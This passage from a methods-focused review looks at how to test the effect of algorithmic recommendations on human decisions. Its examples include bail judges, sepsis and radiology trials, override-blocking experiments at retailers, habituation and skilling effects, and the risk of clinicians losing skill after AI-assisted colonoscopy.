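Results from one county may not hold in another. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a similar score was available to morning screening teams but not to afternoon teams. It slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children, had no clear effect on higher-risk ones, and had less influence over time. This evidence is weaker than a trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, but the researchers couldn't check directly whether the teams already differed before the tool arrived, because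 they had no records of which earlier meetings took place in the morning.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it by studying bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations based on risk levels they could already see. Before June 2011, court officers could tell a judge by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The state legislature then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the risk calculation did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

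Lenient bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk defendants. When Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the policy change, the increase was about 40%. This recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations mattered only because they conveyed information.

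The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in bail decisions at that boundary, compared before and after the law, implied that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the high-risk cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label would have added little to what was already obvious about them.

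Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made lenient mistakes less damaging to judges. Lenient mistakes are the ones that attract blame, because selective labels hide the harsh ones. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), Albright says that after the law, some of the blame for a lenient choice might go to the legislature. Blame can also discourage people from going against harsh advice. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after his office set low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail conflicted with a risk assessment.

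The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to agree than to state a reason for an override. Under any of these explanations, the recommendation could have changed decisions without giving judges new information about the defendant.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out what happens when people dislike a mistake more if they made it against advice than if they had no advice. Their explanations include blame and loss aversion. If a recommendation becomes someone's reference point, a bad result after departing from it may feel like a loss.

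In their model, a judge releases a defendant if the chance of misconduct is no higher than

u ÷ (u + m),

where u is the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and m is the cost of releasing someone who misbehaves. If m is four times u, she should release anyone whose risk is at most 20%. A recommendation to detain adds a personal cost, b, if she releases the defendant and it goes badly. The cut-off then becomes

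u ÷ (u + m + b).

If b is five times u, the cut-off falls to 10%. The same formula illustrates Albright's idea. If a recommendation to release halves the cost of a mistaken release, the cut-off rises from 20% to 33%.

Suppose the tool recommends detaining 100 defendants, and the judge correctly puts each one's risk at 15%, both before and after seeing the recommendation. Without it, she releases all 100, and 15 misbehave, for a loss of 15 × 4 = 60. With the recommendation and the extra blame it brings, she detains all 100, including 85 who would have behaved, for a loss of 85. Her agreement with the tool rises from 0 to 100%, but her decisions get worse. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none, because people stop acting on what they know.

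Exclusion and monotonicity can both hold in this example. All 100 defendants are compliers, and a trial would correctly estimate what following the advice does to them. But the increase in agreement would not measure how much the judge had learned.

### Doctors who meet the advice halfway

When many actions are possible, people can also move toward a recommendation without adopting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical-care doctors. Each treated four to six hypothetical patients with complicated sepsis, choosing among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI's advice. The doctors received advice on all but one randomly chosen case.

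Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose a top-rated option in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, only 31.8% of their choices would have been top-rated. A second group saw several options to consider, and a third saw a list of options to avoid. Neither did better than unaided doctors.

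The single recommendation raised the share of doctors who chose exactly that plan from 8.0% to 26.8%. It also affected some doctors who chose a different plan. Sivaraman and colleagues call a plan adjacent if it differs from the recommended one by a single step, such as the same amount of fluid but one more drug. When the advice was poor, the share of doctors who chose an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this increase isn't quite statistically significant. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. A few doctors wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

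When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the recommended one had the top rating far more often than plans further away. This may be partly due to the six cases used. Moving toward a bad recommendation looks wise if the best plan is one step from it, but would do harm if the best plan were three steps away, in the direction of the doctor's first idea. The experiment also measured specialists' ratings rather than real patients' outcomes.

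A yes-or-no record of adherence can break exclusion. Suppose a hospital recorded only whether doctors gave the exact recommended treatment. Showing the recommendation raised top-rated choices by 9.2 percentage points and exact agreement by 18.8. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that following the advice raises a complier's chance of a top-rated choice by 49 points. That is hard to believe, because if every doctor had followed the advice, the average rate of top-rated choices would have fallen from 47.1% to 31.8%. The ratio wrongly attributes to compliers the gains among doctors who switched from one unrecommended plan to a better one, and who would be recorded as "not followed" in both arms.

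Recording the full treatment plan would remove this violation, but there would be too many kinds of shift for a single ratio to separate, as with prompt and late treatment.

### When the displayed score was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides another reason not to treat low adherence as a failure. The county introduced a child-protection score in August 2016, but a software fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, so call workers sometimes saw an incorrect score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

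The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory" investigations, though a worker could decline one with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They also caught many cases whose displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Overall, their decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one.

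The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong. They had heard the call and could consult the correct records, so a worker who ignored the score completely would also have investigated more of the families whose true risk was high. But they can't all have ignored it, because the share of cases they investigated among those that should have been mandatory rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. These figures include both correctly labelled and unlabelled cases. The score probably influenced workers without replacing their own assessment.

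The fault did not occur at random, and these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might rely on the score more and check the records less. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suspect that the plain display helped. If it had listed the faulty inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list without opening the original records.

### Is there a correct adherence rate?

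De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that trusting a score is different from following it in this setting. A worker can believe that a score accurately summarizes a family's past and still decline to investigate because the new allegation is minor or someone visited the family last week. If a county had pushed all its workers to investigate 90% of "mandatory" cases during the software fault, it would have sent more investigators to the wrong families.

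In principle, we could define the correct rate as the share of cases in which the recommended action is at least as good as what the person would do instead. But that alternative can depend on the advice. A doctor who would have chosen a poor treatment on her own may see a mediocre recommendation, think again, and choose an excellent treatment. Following the recommendation would have been better than her unaided choice but worse than the choice she made after seeing it.

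## Experiments that randomize the display, the content or the right to override

To learn how people would respond to different advice, or what would happen if nobody could override it, researchers have to randomize the advice itself, its format or people's freedom to reject it, not just whether the advice is shown.

| What researchers randomize | What the comparison identifies | What it leaves unknown |
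|---|---|---|
| Whether people see the advice | The effect of showing it and, with exclusion and monotonicity, the effect of following it among compliers | How AI-alone or a different rule would perform |
| Which rule generates the advice | Average outcomes when people use each rule | How people would respond to an untested rule |
| What the advice says about a given case, including planted errors | How far the decision depends on the advice | Results at the system's real error rate |
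| How the advice looks | The effect of each format as a whole | Which feature of a format matters |
| Whether people may override the advice | The gain or loss from overrides | Whether the advice improves on unaided decisions |

Displaying advice can help even when the advice imitates the people who receive it. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer trained a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer on that person's past prices. In a trial, they showed each salesperson recommendations from their own model, and profit rose. The model lacked the salesperson's private information but, unlike the salesperson, applied the same pricing policy every time.

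Researchers can also vary the display to learn which cases need advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, gave each case to at least two people, one with supporting information and one without. They used the difference in errors to train a policy that shows the information only where it should help. In two user studies, people did at least as well under this policy as when they chose when to see the information. Different people handled each case, so the policy reflects what helps an average person and may not suit a particular one.

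Varying what the advice says reveals influence that only showing or hiding it would miss. Suppose doctors treat 50% of simulated patients without advice, 70% after advice to treat and 35% after advice not to treat. Under monotonicity, the doctor would do whatever the system recommended in 35% of cases (70 − 35). A trial that only showed or hid the advice to treat would find 20% (70 − 50), because it would miss the 15% of cases (50 − 35) in which the doctor would treat without advice but not after advice against it.

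The South Korean pension experiment varied content in this way with aggressive and conservative portfolios, and the résumé experiment with simulated biased systems. People respond to the whole system, so if planted errors are more frequent or more obvious than real ones, people may stop trusting the advice, and the experiment won't show how they would treat the system's real mistakes.

### The hiring game

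McLaughlin and Spiess randomized whole recommendation rules in an online game in which 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew whether an applicant wanted a job in engineering, sales or communications, but not the applicant's personality type, from A to E. The algorithms had access to the type but not the job. A chart showed all participants how the job and type together determined whether an applicant was good. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Perfect use of either the job or the type alone would lead to the correct decision 76% of the time.

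The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring every type in which at least half of the applicants were good. This included type E, in which three of the five were good. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants could recognize as good without help, and only one of the other three type E applicants was good. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore built a second algorithm that ignored engineers and recommended against hiring type E, but gave the same advice on every other type. Two further versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, where participants could do fairly well by themselves.

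We can calculate from the paper's data how accurate participants would have been if they had followed each rule exactly. Where a rule gave no recommendation, we use the unaided group's accuracy.

| Advice | Correct decisions | If followed exactly | Gain from deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – | – |
| Most accurate | 76.2% | 76% | 0.2 points |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 72% | 9.6 points |
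| Most accurate, no advice on types B and C | 78.8% | about 75% | about 4 points |
| Complementary, no advice on types B and C | 80.1% | about 71% | about 9 points |

Switching from the most accurate rule to the complementary one makes the advice 4 points worse but raises the gain from people's deviations by 9.4 points, so decisions improve by 5.4 points (standard error about 0.9). Participants deviated from the complementary advice more often (25.6% of the time, against 19.7%), so a company that chose the rule with higher adherence would get worse decisions.

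Participants still did not make full use of the advice. Someone who hired every engineer and followed the complementary rule for everybody else would have made 88% of decisions correctly. With the version that gave no advice on types B and C, a perfectly rational participant would have made 96% correctly, yet real participants did no better than with the simpler rule. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people decide less well when a rule is too complex.

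Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how their algorithm worked. The differences between rules were larger among the people who answered everything correctly. That comparison is less trustworthy than the main one, because more people may fail the questions about a complicated rule than about a simple one, so the remaining groups may differ by more than chance.

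The bigger limitation is that the researchers knew exactly what private information participants had, so they knew to leave judgments about the engineers to them. An employer rarely knows what its managers will learn in an interview. The game still shows that the best algorithm for making decisions alone can be the wrong one for advising people.

### Blocking overrides

A trial that blocked overrides could show whether the 300 untreated patients in the first hospital would recover 45% or 35% of the time with treatment. The hospital would record each override and then, in a random half of these cases, carry out the system's recommendation anyway. The difference in outcomes would be

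E[Y | override blocked] − E[Y | override allowed] = E[Y(R) − Y(1 − R) | D ≠ R, Z = 1],

where D is the decision the doctor recorded. This is the effect of following the advice in exactly the cases where doctors rejected it, with no selection term. The answer would be +5 points in one version of the example and −5 in the other.

Few doctors would agree to such a trial, because Hart's patient could have received the fluids he refused to give her. Retailers can run one more easily. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a car-parts retailer whose tool flagged products for removal from its stores. For each flagged product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and let its merchants decide in the rest.

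The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, but reduced it for mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that newer products have a short sales history, so the tool has little data and a merchant's knowledge can help more.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report two larger trials at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts for each country, and managers who specialize in one kind of clothing can replace them with a single, deeper discount for all countries.

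In the first trial, Zalando blocked overrides for 15 days in a random selection of product groups, without telling the managers. The trial covered about 33,000 products and was limited to the half of the overrides that a company forecast rated worst. Prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but profit increased by 237%. That percentage makes the gain look bigger than it was, because the starting profit was probably small. With the overrides in place, profit was positive in one half of the sample and negative in the other.

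The second trial covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treated groups for 13 days. Among products that managers wanted to discount, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no significant change in profit overall. Blocking the overrides that the forecast rated above the median reduced profit. Blocking the others appeared to increase profit, as in the first trial, but this time the increase was not statistically significant.

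At both companies, a complete ban would have prevented profitable overrides along with costly ones. Zalando could do better by blocking only the overrides it forecasts will perform poorly. People may not choose well which recommendations to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

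Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount. Zalando's managers sometimes cut prices to clear stock they expect to go unsold otherwise, and the cost of unsold clothes might appear only at the end of the season. Blocking the overrides may also have affected other products. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm slightly lowered their prices to balance the increases.

The secrecy of the trials also limits what they can show. Managers went on proposing discounts as usual, so the results measure only the value of the discounts they normally choose. If Zalando openly took away their power to override, managers might stop watching the market closely and miss serious mistakes by the algorithm.

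### The same system in different formats

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. Twenty-four, chosen at random, worked without help. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model much weaker than current ones, in one of three formats. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

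| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Agreement when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

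Where the table gives a range for agreement, the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning looks like the best format, but GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the trial changed the content of the advice along with its format. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better than the other advised groups. But when the analysis included only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This second analysis uses fewer cases and could miss a real benefit, but the evidence for the format itself is clearly weaker than the 12-point gain suggests.

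The last column of the table has a similar weakness. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a list of five diagnoses encourages doctors to follow wrong advice, perhaps because a list seems to cover every possibility. But GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases depending on the format, and radiologists may have made some of the same mistakes unaided. Comparing their answers on those cases with the control group's would show how much of their agreement with GPT-4 the advice caused.

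In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, and everyone saw an AI's overall verdict. Some randomly assigned groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, some saw explanations, and some saw both. The researchers selected listings so that the AI was equally accurate where the two separate verdicts agreed and where they disagreed, at exactly 75% in each case.

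| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The additional information made people follow the AI more often but showed no sign of helping them tell good advice from bad. Decisions improved because most of the advice was good. If the AI had been right half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, correct decisions would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. In the real experiment, always agreeing with the AI would have produced 75% correct decisions, more than any of the four groups achieved.

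The experiment could have missed a small improvement in spotting errors. With 60 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 6 points between two groups, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It also had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the matching decisions the advice caused.

### How many cases a trial needs

The hospital trial needs far more cases than these experiments, because showing the advice changes recovery by only 2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is

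cases per arm = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference)²,

where p is the average recovery rate in the two arms. With recovery of 64% when the advice is hidden and 66% when it is shown, this gives 16 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.02², or 9,100 cases per arm.

Many of those cases don't help measure the advice's effect, because doctors would treat 500 of every 1,000 patients anyway and confirming their choice doesn't change the outcome. If doctors recorded a provisional decision first, the hospital could randomize the display only for the 500 patients whose doctors disagreed with the recommendation. Of these 500, 240 recover if the advice stays hidden (48%) and 260 if doctors see it (52%). The difference is now 4 points, so the trial needs 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04², or 2,500 cases per arm.

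Disagreements make up half of all cases, so the hospital would have to collect provisional decisions for about 10,000 patients to find 5,000 disagreements, while the simple trial needs 18,200 patients. The 4-point effect in those disagreements is equivalent to a 2-point effect across the whole hospital.

This design has drawbacks besides the time it takes from doctors. As with the veterinary radiologists, committing to an answer first may make doctors less responsive to the advice, so the result may not hold for a hospital that shows the advice from the start. The trial would also miss any effect of advice that agrees with the doctor, such as faster treatment or a skipped second look.

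Both calculations assume that the hospital randomizes patients one by one. It might prefer to randomize doctors, because seeing advice on some patients can change how a doctor decides about others, a source of bias that Wang and Baiocchi examine. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

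1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, and the simple trial needs about 18,000 patients per arm.

### Withholding advice and planting errors

Hiding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps. Patients whose clinicians don't see the advice still receive ordinary care, and without a trial a harmful alert could remain in use for years. The justification weakens as evidence of a benefit grows. A hospital could then compare two versions of the advice, or introduce the system ward by ward in random order until every ward has it. It could also show all the most urgent alerts and randomize only the rest. This would protect the patients at greatest risk, but the trial would no longer measure the effect of advice on them.

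Planting errors in real care is much harder to defend. The experiment works only if some doctors miss the errors, so its designers must expect some patients to receive worse treatment with no benefit to themselves. Using simulated or past cases avoids this harm. Researchers can also study mistakes that a system really made, as the car-price experiment did. In live use, they could take two credible algorithms and, wherever the two disagree, randomly choose which recommendation to show. This varies the content without anyone giving advice they know to be wrong.

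Zalando reduced the risk of blocking overrides by starting with those it expected to lose money. It also randomized products instead of customers, since most online retailers consider it unethical to charge people different prices for the same item. It deceived its managers, but the main risk was to its own revenue. A hospital that secretly carried out treatments its doctors had rejected would put patients at risk and deceive their doctors. It could instead require a second doctor's opinion on a random half of overrides. This would measure the value of reviewing overrides, which is more useful to a hospital that doesn't intend to abolish them.

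## How repeated use of advice distorts experiments

A trial that shows advice on a random half of cases treats each case as a separate experiment, but one doctor may decide hundreds of those cases, and she remembers the advice she has already seen. She may start applying the system's rule to patients whose advice is hidden, or stop looking for signs that the system usually flags. Her decisions on the hidden cases then no longer show how she would decide if she had never seen the system's advice.

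Results from the cases with advice can also be misleading. A doctor who sees advice on every second patient still has to diagnose the others on her own. If she saw it on every patient, she might come to rely on it much more, or get tired of it. Randomization still makes the two groups of patients alike, but the trial measures the effect of advice on a doctor who gets it half the time, and few hospitals plan to use it that way.

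### The decision-maker as part of the intervention

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge's willingness to follow advice depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the trial, though researchers often treat it as a fixed trait. They define a judge's responsiveness as the chance that she adopts a recommendation that conflicts with what she would otherwise do. In one of their models, responsiveness rises with the share of earlier cases in which she saw advice. In another, it falls as she sees more high-risk warnings, because she can act on only so many. It can also fall as she sees the algorithm make mistakes. But a bail judge may not learn about a mistake before the next case, and she never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

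Suppose a tool disagrees with a judge in 20% of cases, always recommending bail where she would release. She adopts its recommendation in 40% of these disagreements if she gets advice in half her cases, and in 60% if she gets it in all of them. A trial that randomly assigns advice to half her cases would show that it raises her bail rate by 8 percentage points in those cases, but full use would raise the rate by 12. If a judge instead tires of high-risk warnings as she sees more of them, the trial would overstate the effect of full use, which would give her twice as many warnings.

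The Dane County trial, which randomized by case with essentially one judge, could have this problem. Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected carry-over that depends on the overall share of cases with the printout, because it reshuffles the order of cases but keeps that share the same. If the judge's responsiveness depended on the share, it would have settled at a steady level after a while, and the order would have made little difference.

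To see how large the error could be, Raji and Liu divided the Dane County cases among simulated judges who saw the assessment in different shares of their cases. For non-white women, this changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten. But the simulated judges behaved as the model assumed, so the simulation is not evidence that the real judge behaved that way.

### Four effects of exposure

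So far, D(0) and D(1) have described decisions without and with advice, regardless of what the person saw before. Wang and Baiocchi also let the decision depend on that history. Let D(h, z) be the decision on the current case, where h is 1 if the person saw advice on every earlier case and 0 if they saw it on none, and z is 1 if they see advice on the current case and 0 if they don't. Four comparisons are useful.

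| Effect | Definition | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Global | E[Y(D(1, 1)) − Y(D(0, 0))] | Always having advice with never having it |
| Immediate | E[Y(D(0, 1)) − Y(D(0, 0))] | Seeing advice for the first time with never having it |
| Habituation | E[Y(D(1, 1)) − Y(D(0, 1))] | Being used to advice with seeing it for the first time |
| Skilling | E[Y(D(1, 0)) − Y(D(0, 0))] | Losing advice after regular use with never having had it |

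Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels the two D(0, 1) terms, so

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people do worse at first but learn to use the system. A hospital could let doctors practise on old cases before they use the system on patients, or make the display easier to understand. A trial that stopped early might lead the hospital to abandon a system that would have become useful.

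If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, the benefit wears off. Doctors may have stopped checking the advice or started ignoring it. These problems need different remedies, but the signs of the effects alone don't distinguish them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors. Agreement rates would also help, since they should rise if doctors have stopped checking the advice and fall if they are ignoring it.

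### Two hospitals with the same trial result

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is right 80% of the time, and Y = 1 means a correct decision. At one hospital, doctors match the recommendation in 60% of cases without seeing it, in 80% when half their cases carry advice, and in 90% when all of them do. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that matching is unrelated to whether the advice is right. A decision that matches is then right 80% of the time, and one that doesn't match is right 20% of the time. If q is the share that match,

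accuracy = 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q).

Accuracy is 56% without advice, 68% on the advised cases in a trial that shows advice half the time, and 74% when advice is always shown. The trial measures a gain of 12 points, but the hospital would gain 18 by switching the system on for everyone.

At another hospital, doctors are enthusiastic at first but develop alert fatigue, which means that they pay less attention as the alerts pile up.

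| | Growing reliance | Alert fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Match without advice | 60% | 60% |
| Match on first seeing advice | 70% | 90% |
| Match when half of cases carry advice | 80% | 80% |
| Match when all cases carry advice | 90% | 70% |
| Immediate effect on accuracy | +6 points | +18 points |
| Habituation effect | +12 points | −12 points |
| Global effect | +18 points | +6 points |
| Result of the case-by-case trial | +12 points | +12 points |

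The two trials produce the same result, although full use would help one hospital three times as much as the other. Agreement rose early in one trial and fell in the other, but predicting the effect of full use from those trends would require an assumption about how behaviour changes with exposure.

Growing reliance improves accuracy here only because the advice is usually right. If the advice were right less than half the time, relying on it more would make decisions worse.

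The trial's estimate can be even less accurate if doctors learn when to trust the system. Suppose that in the trial they match 80% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, while under full use they match 90% and 50%. The measured gain is then 16 points in the trial, while the gain under full use is 26.

Showing advice on more cases reduces the error. If reliance grows in proportion to exposure, a trial that showed advice on 90% of cases at the first hospital would find a gain of about 17 points, close to the true 18. But because advice would be hidden on so few cases, the trial would need almost three times as many cases in total for the same precision. It also would not correct for changes in doctors' unaided decisions.

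### Starting and stopping at random times

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing when each person starts or stops receiving advice. In their stepped double-wedge design, some doctors have advice throughout the trial, some never have it, some gain it at a random time, and some lose it at a random time. The staggered starts and stops form two wedges on a chart of who has advice when.

In the sixth month, for example, an analyst can estimate the immediate effect by comparing doctors who have just started receiving advice with those who have never had it. Comparing doctors who have just lost advice with those who have never had it gives the skilling effect. Comparing doctors who have had advice all along with those who have just started receiving it gives the habituation effect, and comparing them with those who have never had it gives the global effect. The design assumes one decision per period,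 so if a period lasts a month, the "immediate" effect will include some habituation.

This design needs a larger sample because once a doctor has gained or lost advice, her later decisions no longer help estimate the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for dividing doctors among the groups. In a trial with five periods, it leaves only about 27% of doctors for the global comparison in the last period. A trial that keeps each doctor either with or without advice from start to finish uses all of them in every period, so it is better for a hospital that only wants the global effect.

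That simpler trial can't show why the effect changes, though. If advice helps more in December than in January, the doctors may have got used to it, become more experienced in general, or started seeing different patients. The double wedge separates these explanations because some doctors see the advice for the first time in December.

The choice between the double wedge and randomizing cases depends on how strong the carry-over is. Randomizing cases gives a biased estimate, but a more precise one, because the analyst can compare decisions by the same doctor. Wang and Baiocchi simulated growing reliance to see when the double wedge has the smaller typical error from bias and chance combined. If full exposure raises agreement by 20 points, as in the first hospital, the double wedge does better with more than about 175 decision-makers. If it raises agreement by only 5 points, the double wedge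 needs more than about 3,700 to do better. In their simulations of alert fatigue, the double wedge did better only when the carry-over was strongest and the trial had more than about 5,800 decision-makers.

Real trials are usually much smaller. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and mid-2026, with a median of 89 decision-makers. Only 51, or 19%, examined whether the effect changed with exposure or carried over after the advice ended, even though every trial gave some people advice more than once. In 52 trials, the researchers randomized individual decisions. In another 65, each person worked with advice in one stage and without it in another, so habits from one stage could affect the next.

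The figure of 51 is approximate. An AI tool did the searching and screening, and one researcher then checked its data by hand and made 36 corrections to how it had classified repeated exposure. Many of the trials may also have been too short for habits to form, since the median was 28 decisions per person.

### Do people lose skill?

If doctors get worse at working without the advice, their results on trial cases where it is hidden get worse too, and the advice looks better than it is. This may have happened in a colonoscopy trial at four Polish centres, where software that spots polyps was switched on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

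| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Comparing only the last two rows suggests that the AI raised detection by 3 points, even though detection with the AI was 3 points lower than before it arrived. Chance could explain either difference, but it is a less likely explanation for the 6-point fall in unaided detection (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). That fall came within months among 19 doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

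The AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its national screening programme during the study, which let the centres take many more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that differences between the earlier and later patients probably remain despite the statistical adjustment. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Advanced adenomas matter more for preventing cancer, and the average number found per colonoscopy did not change.

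The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but most of the rise from before to after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average.

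These results don't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a drop of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors did their last colonoscopies an average of about two years after they joined the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies could also be reconciled if the harm is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped completely. Neither study followed doctors who never used AI over the same period, and measuring the skilling effect requires that comparison.

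In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes the evidence for lost skill as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes only from the Polish study.

Randomized experiments outside medicine provide a cleaner test over a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, a language model that had the answers in its instructions, and then removed the model without warning. In the more careful of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 77%.

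The 6-point difference estimates a negative skilling effect, but it doesn't mean anyone forgot how to do fractions. The other group had just practised on 11 problems by themselves, while most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. Missed practice is a serious concern for trainee doctors, but the experiment is less relevant to a specialist with 20 years' experience. People were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so some may not have tried once the help was gone.

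People who asked for answers later solved fewer problems (65%) than people who asked for hints (76%). They chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people. The same caveat applies to a comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had requested help with logic puzzles later solved fewer per minute than people who had not.

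Another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm after researchers removed the AI, and modest gains for less-educated participants. But its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished with the AI's help. Remembering a good answer is easier than solving a new problem, so this result doesn't contradict the fraction experiment.

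### What the four effects leave out

The four effects assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and recommends a single, definite action. Chatbots like the one in the fraction experiment don't fit this description well, because they write free text that depends on what the user asks. Some also adapt to the user over time. If a doctor and her AI assistant both change, an improvement in her decisions could come from either. A hospital could freeze the software during a trial, but might replace that version soon after the results came in.

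Wang and Baiocchi also assume that doctors don't affect one another. But a doctor may hear from colleagues that the alerts are useless, or find the intensive care beds filled by patients whom other doctors admitted after alerts. The hospital system could randomize whole hospitals instead, but it would then have far fewer units to compare. A trial that lasts a few months also can't show what happens to doctors who use the same kind of system for ten years.

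## Randomized trials of AI advice in medical care

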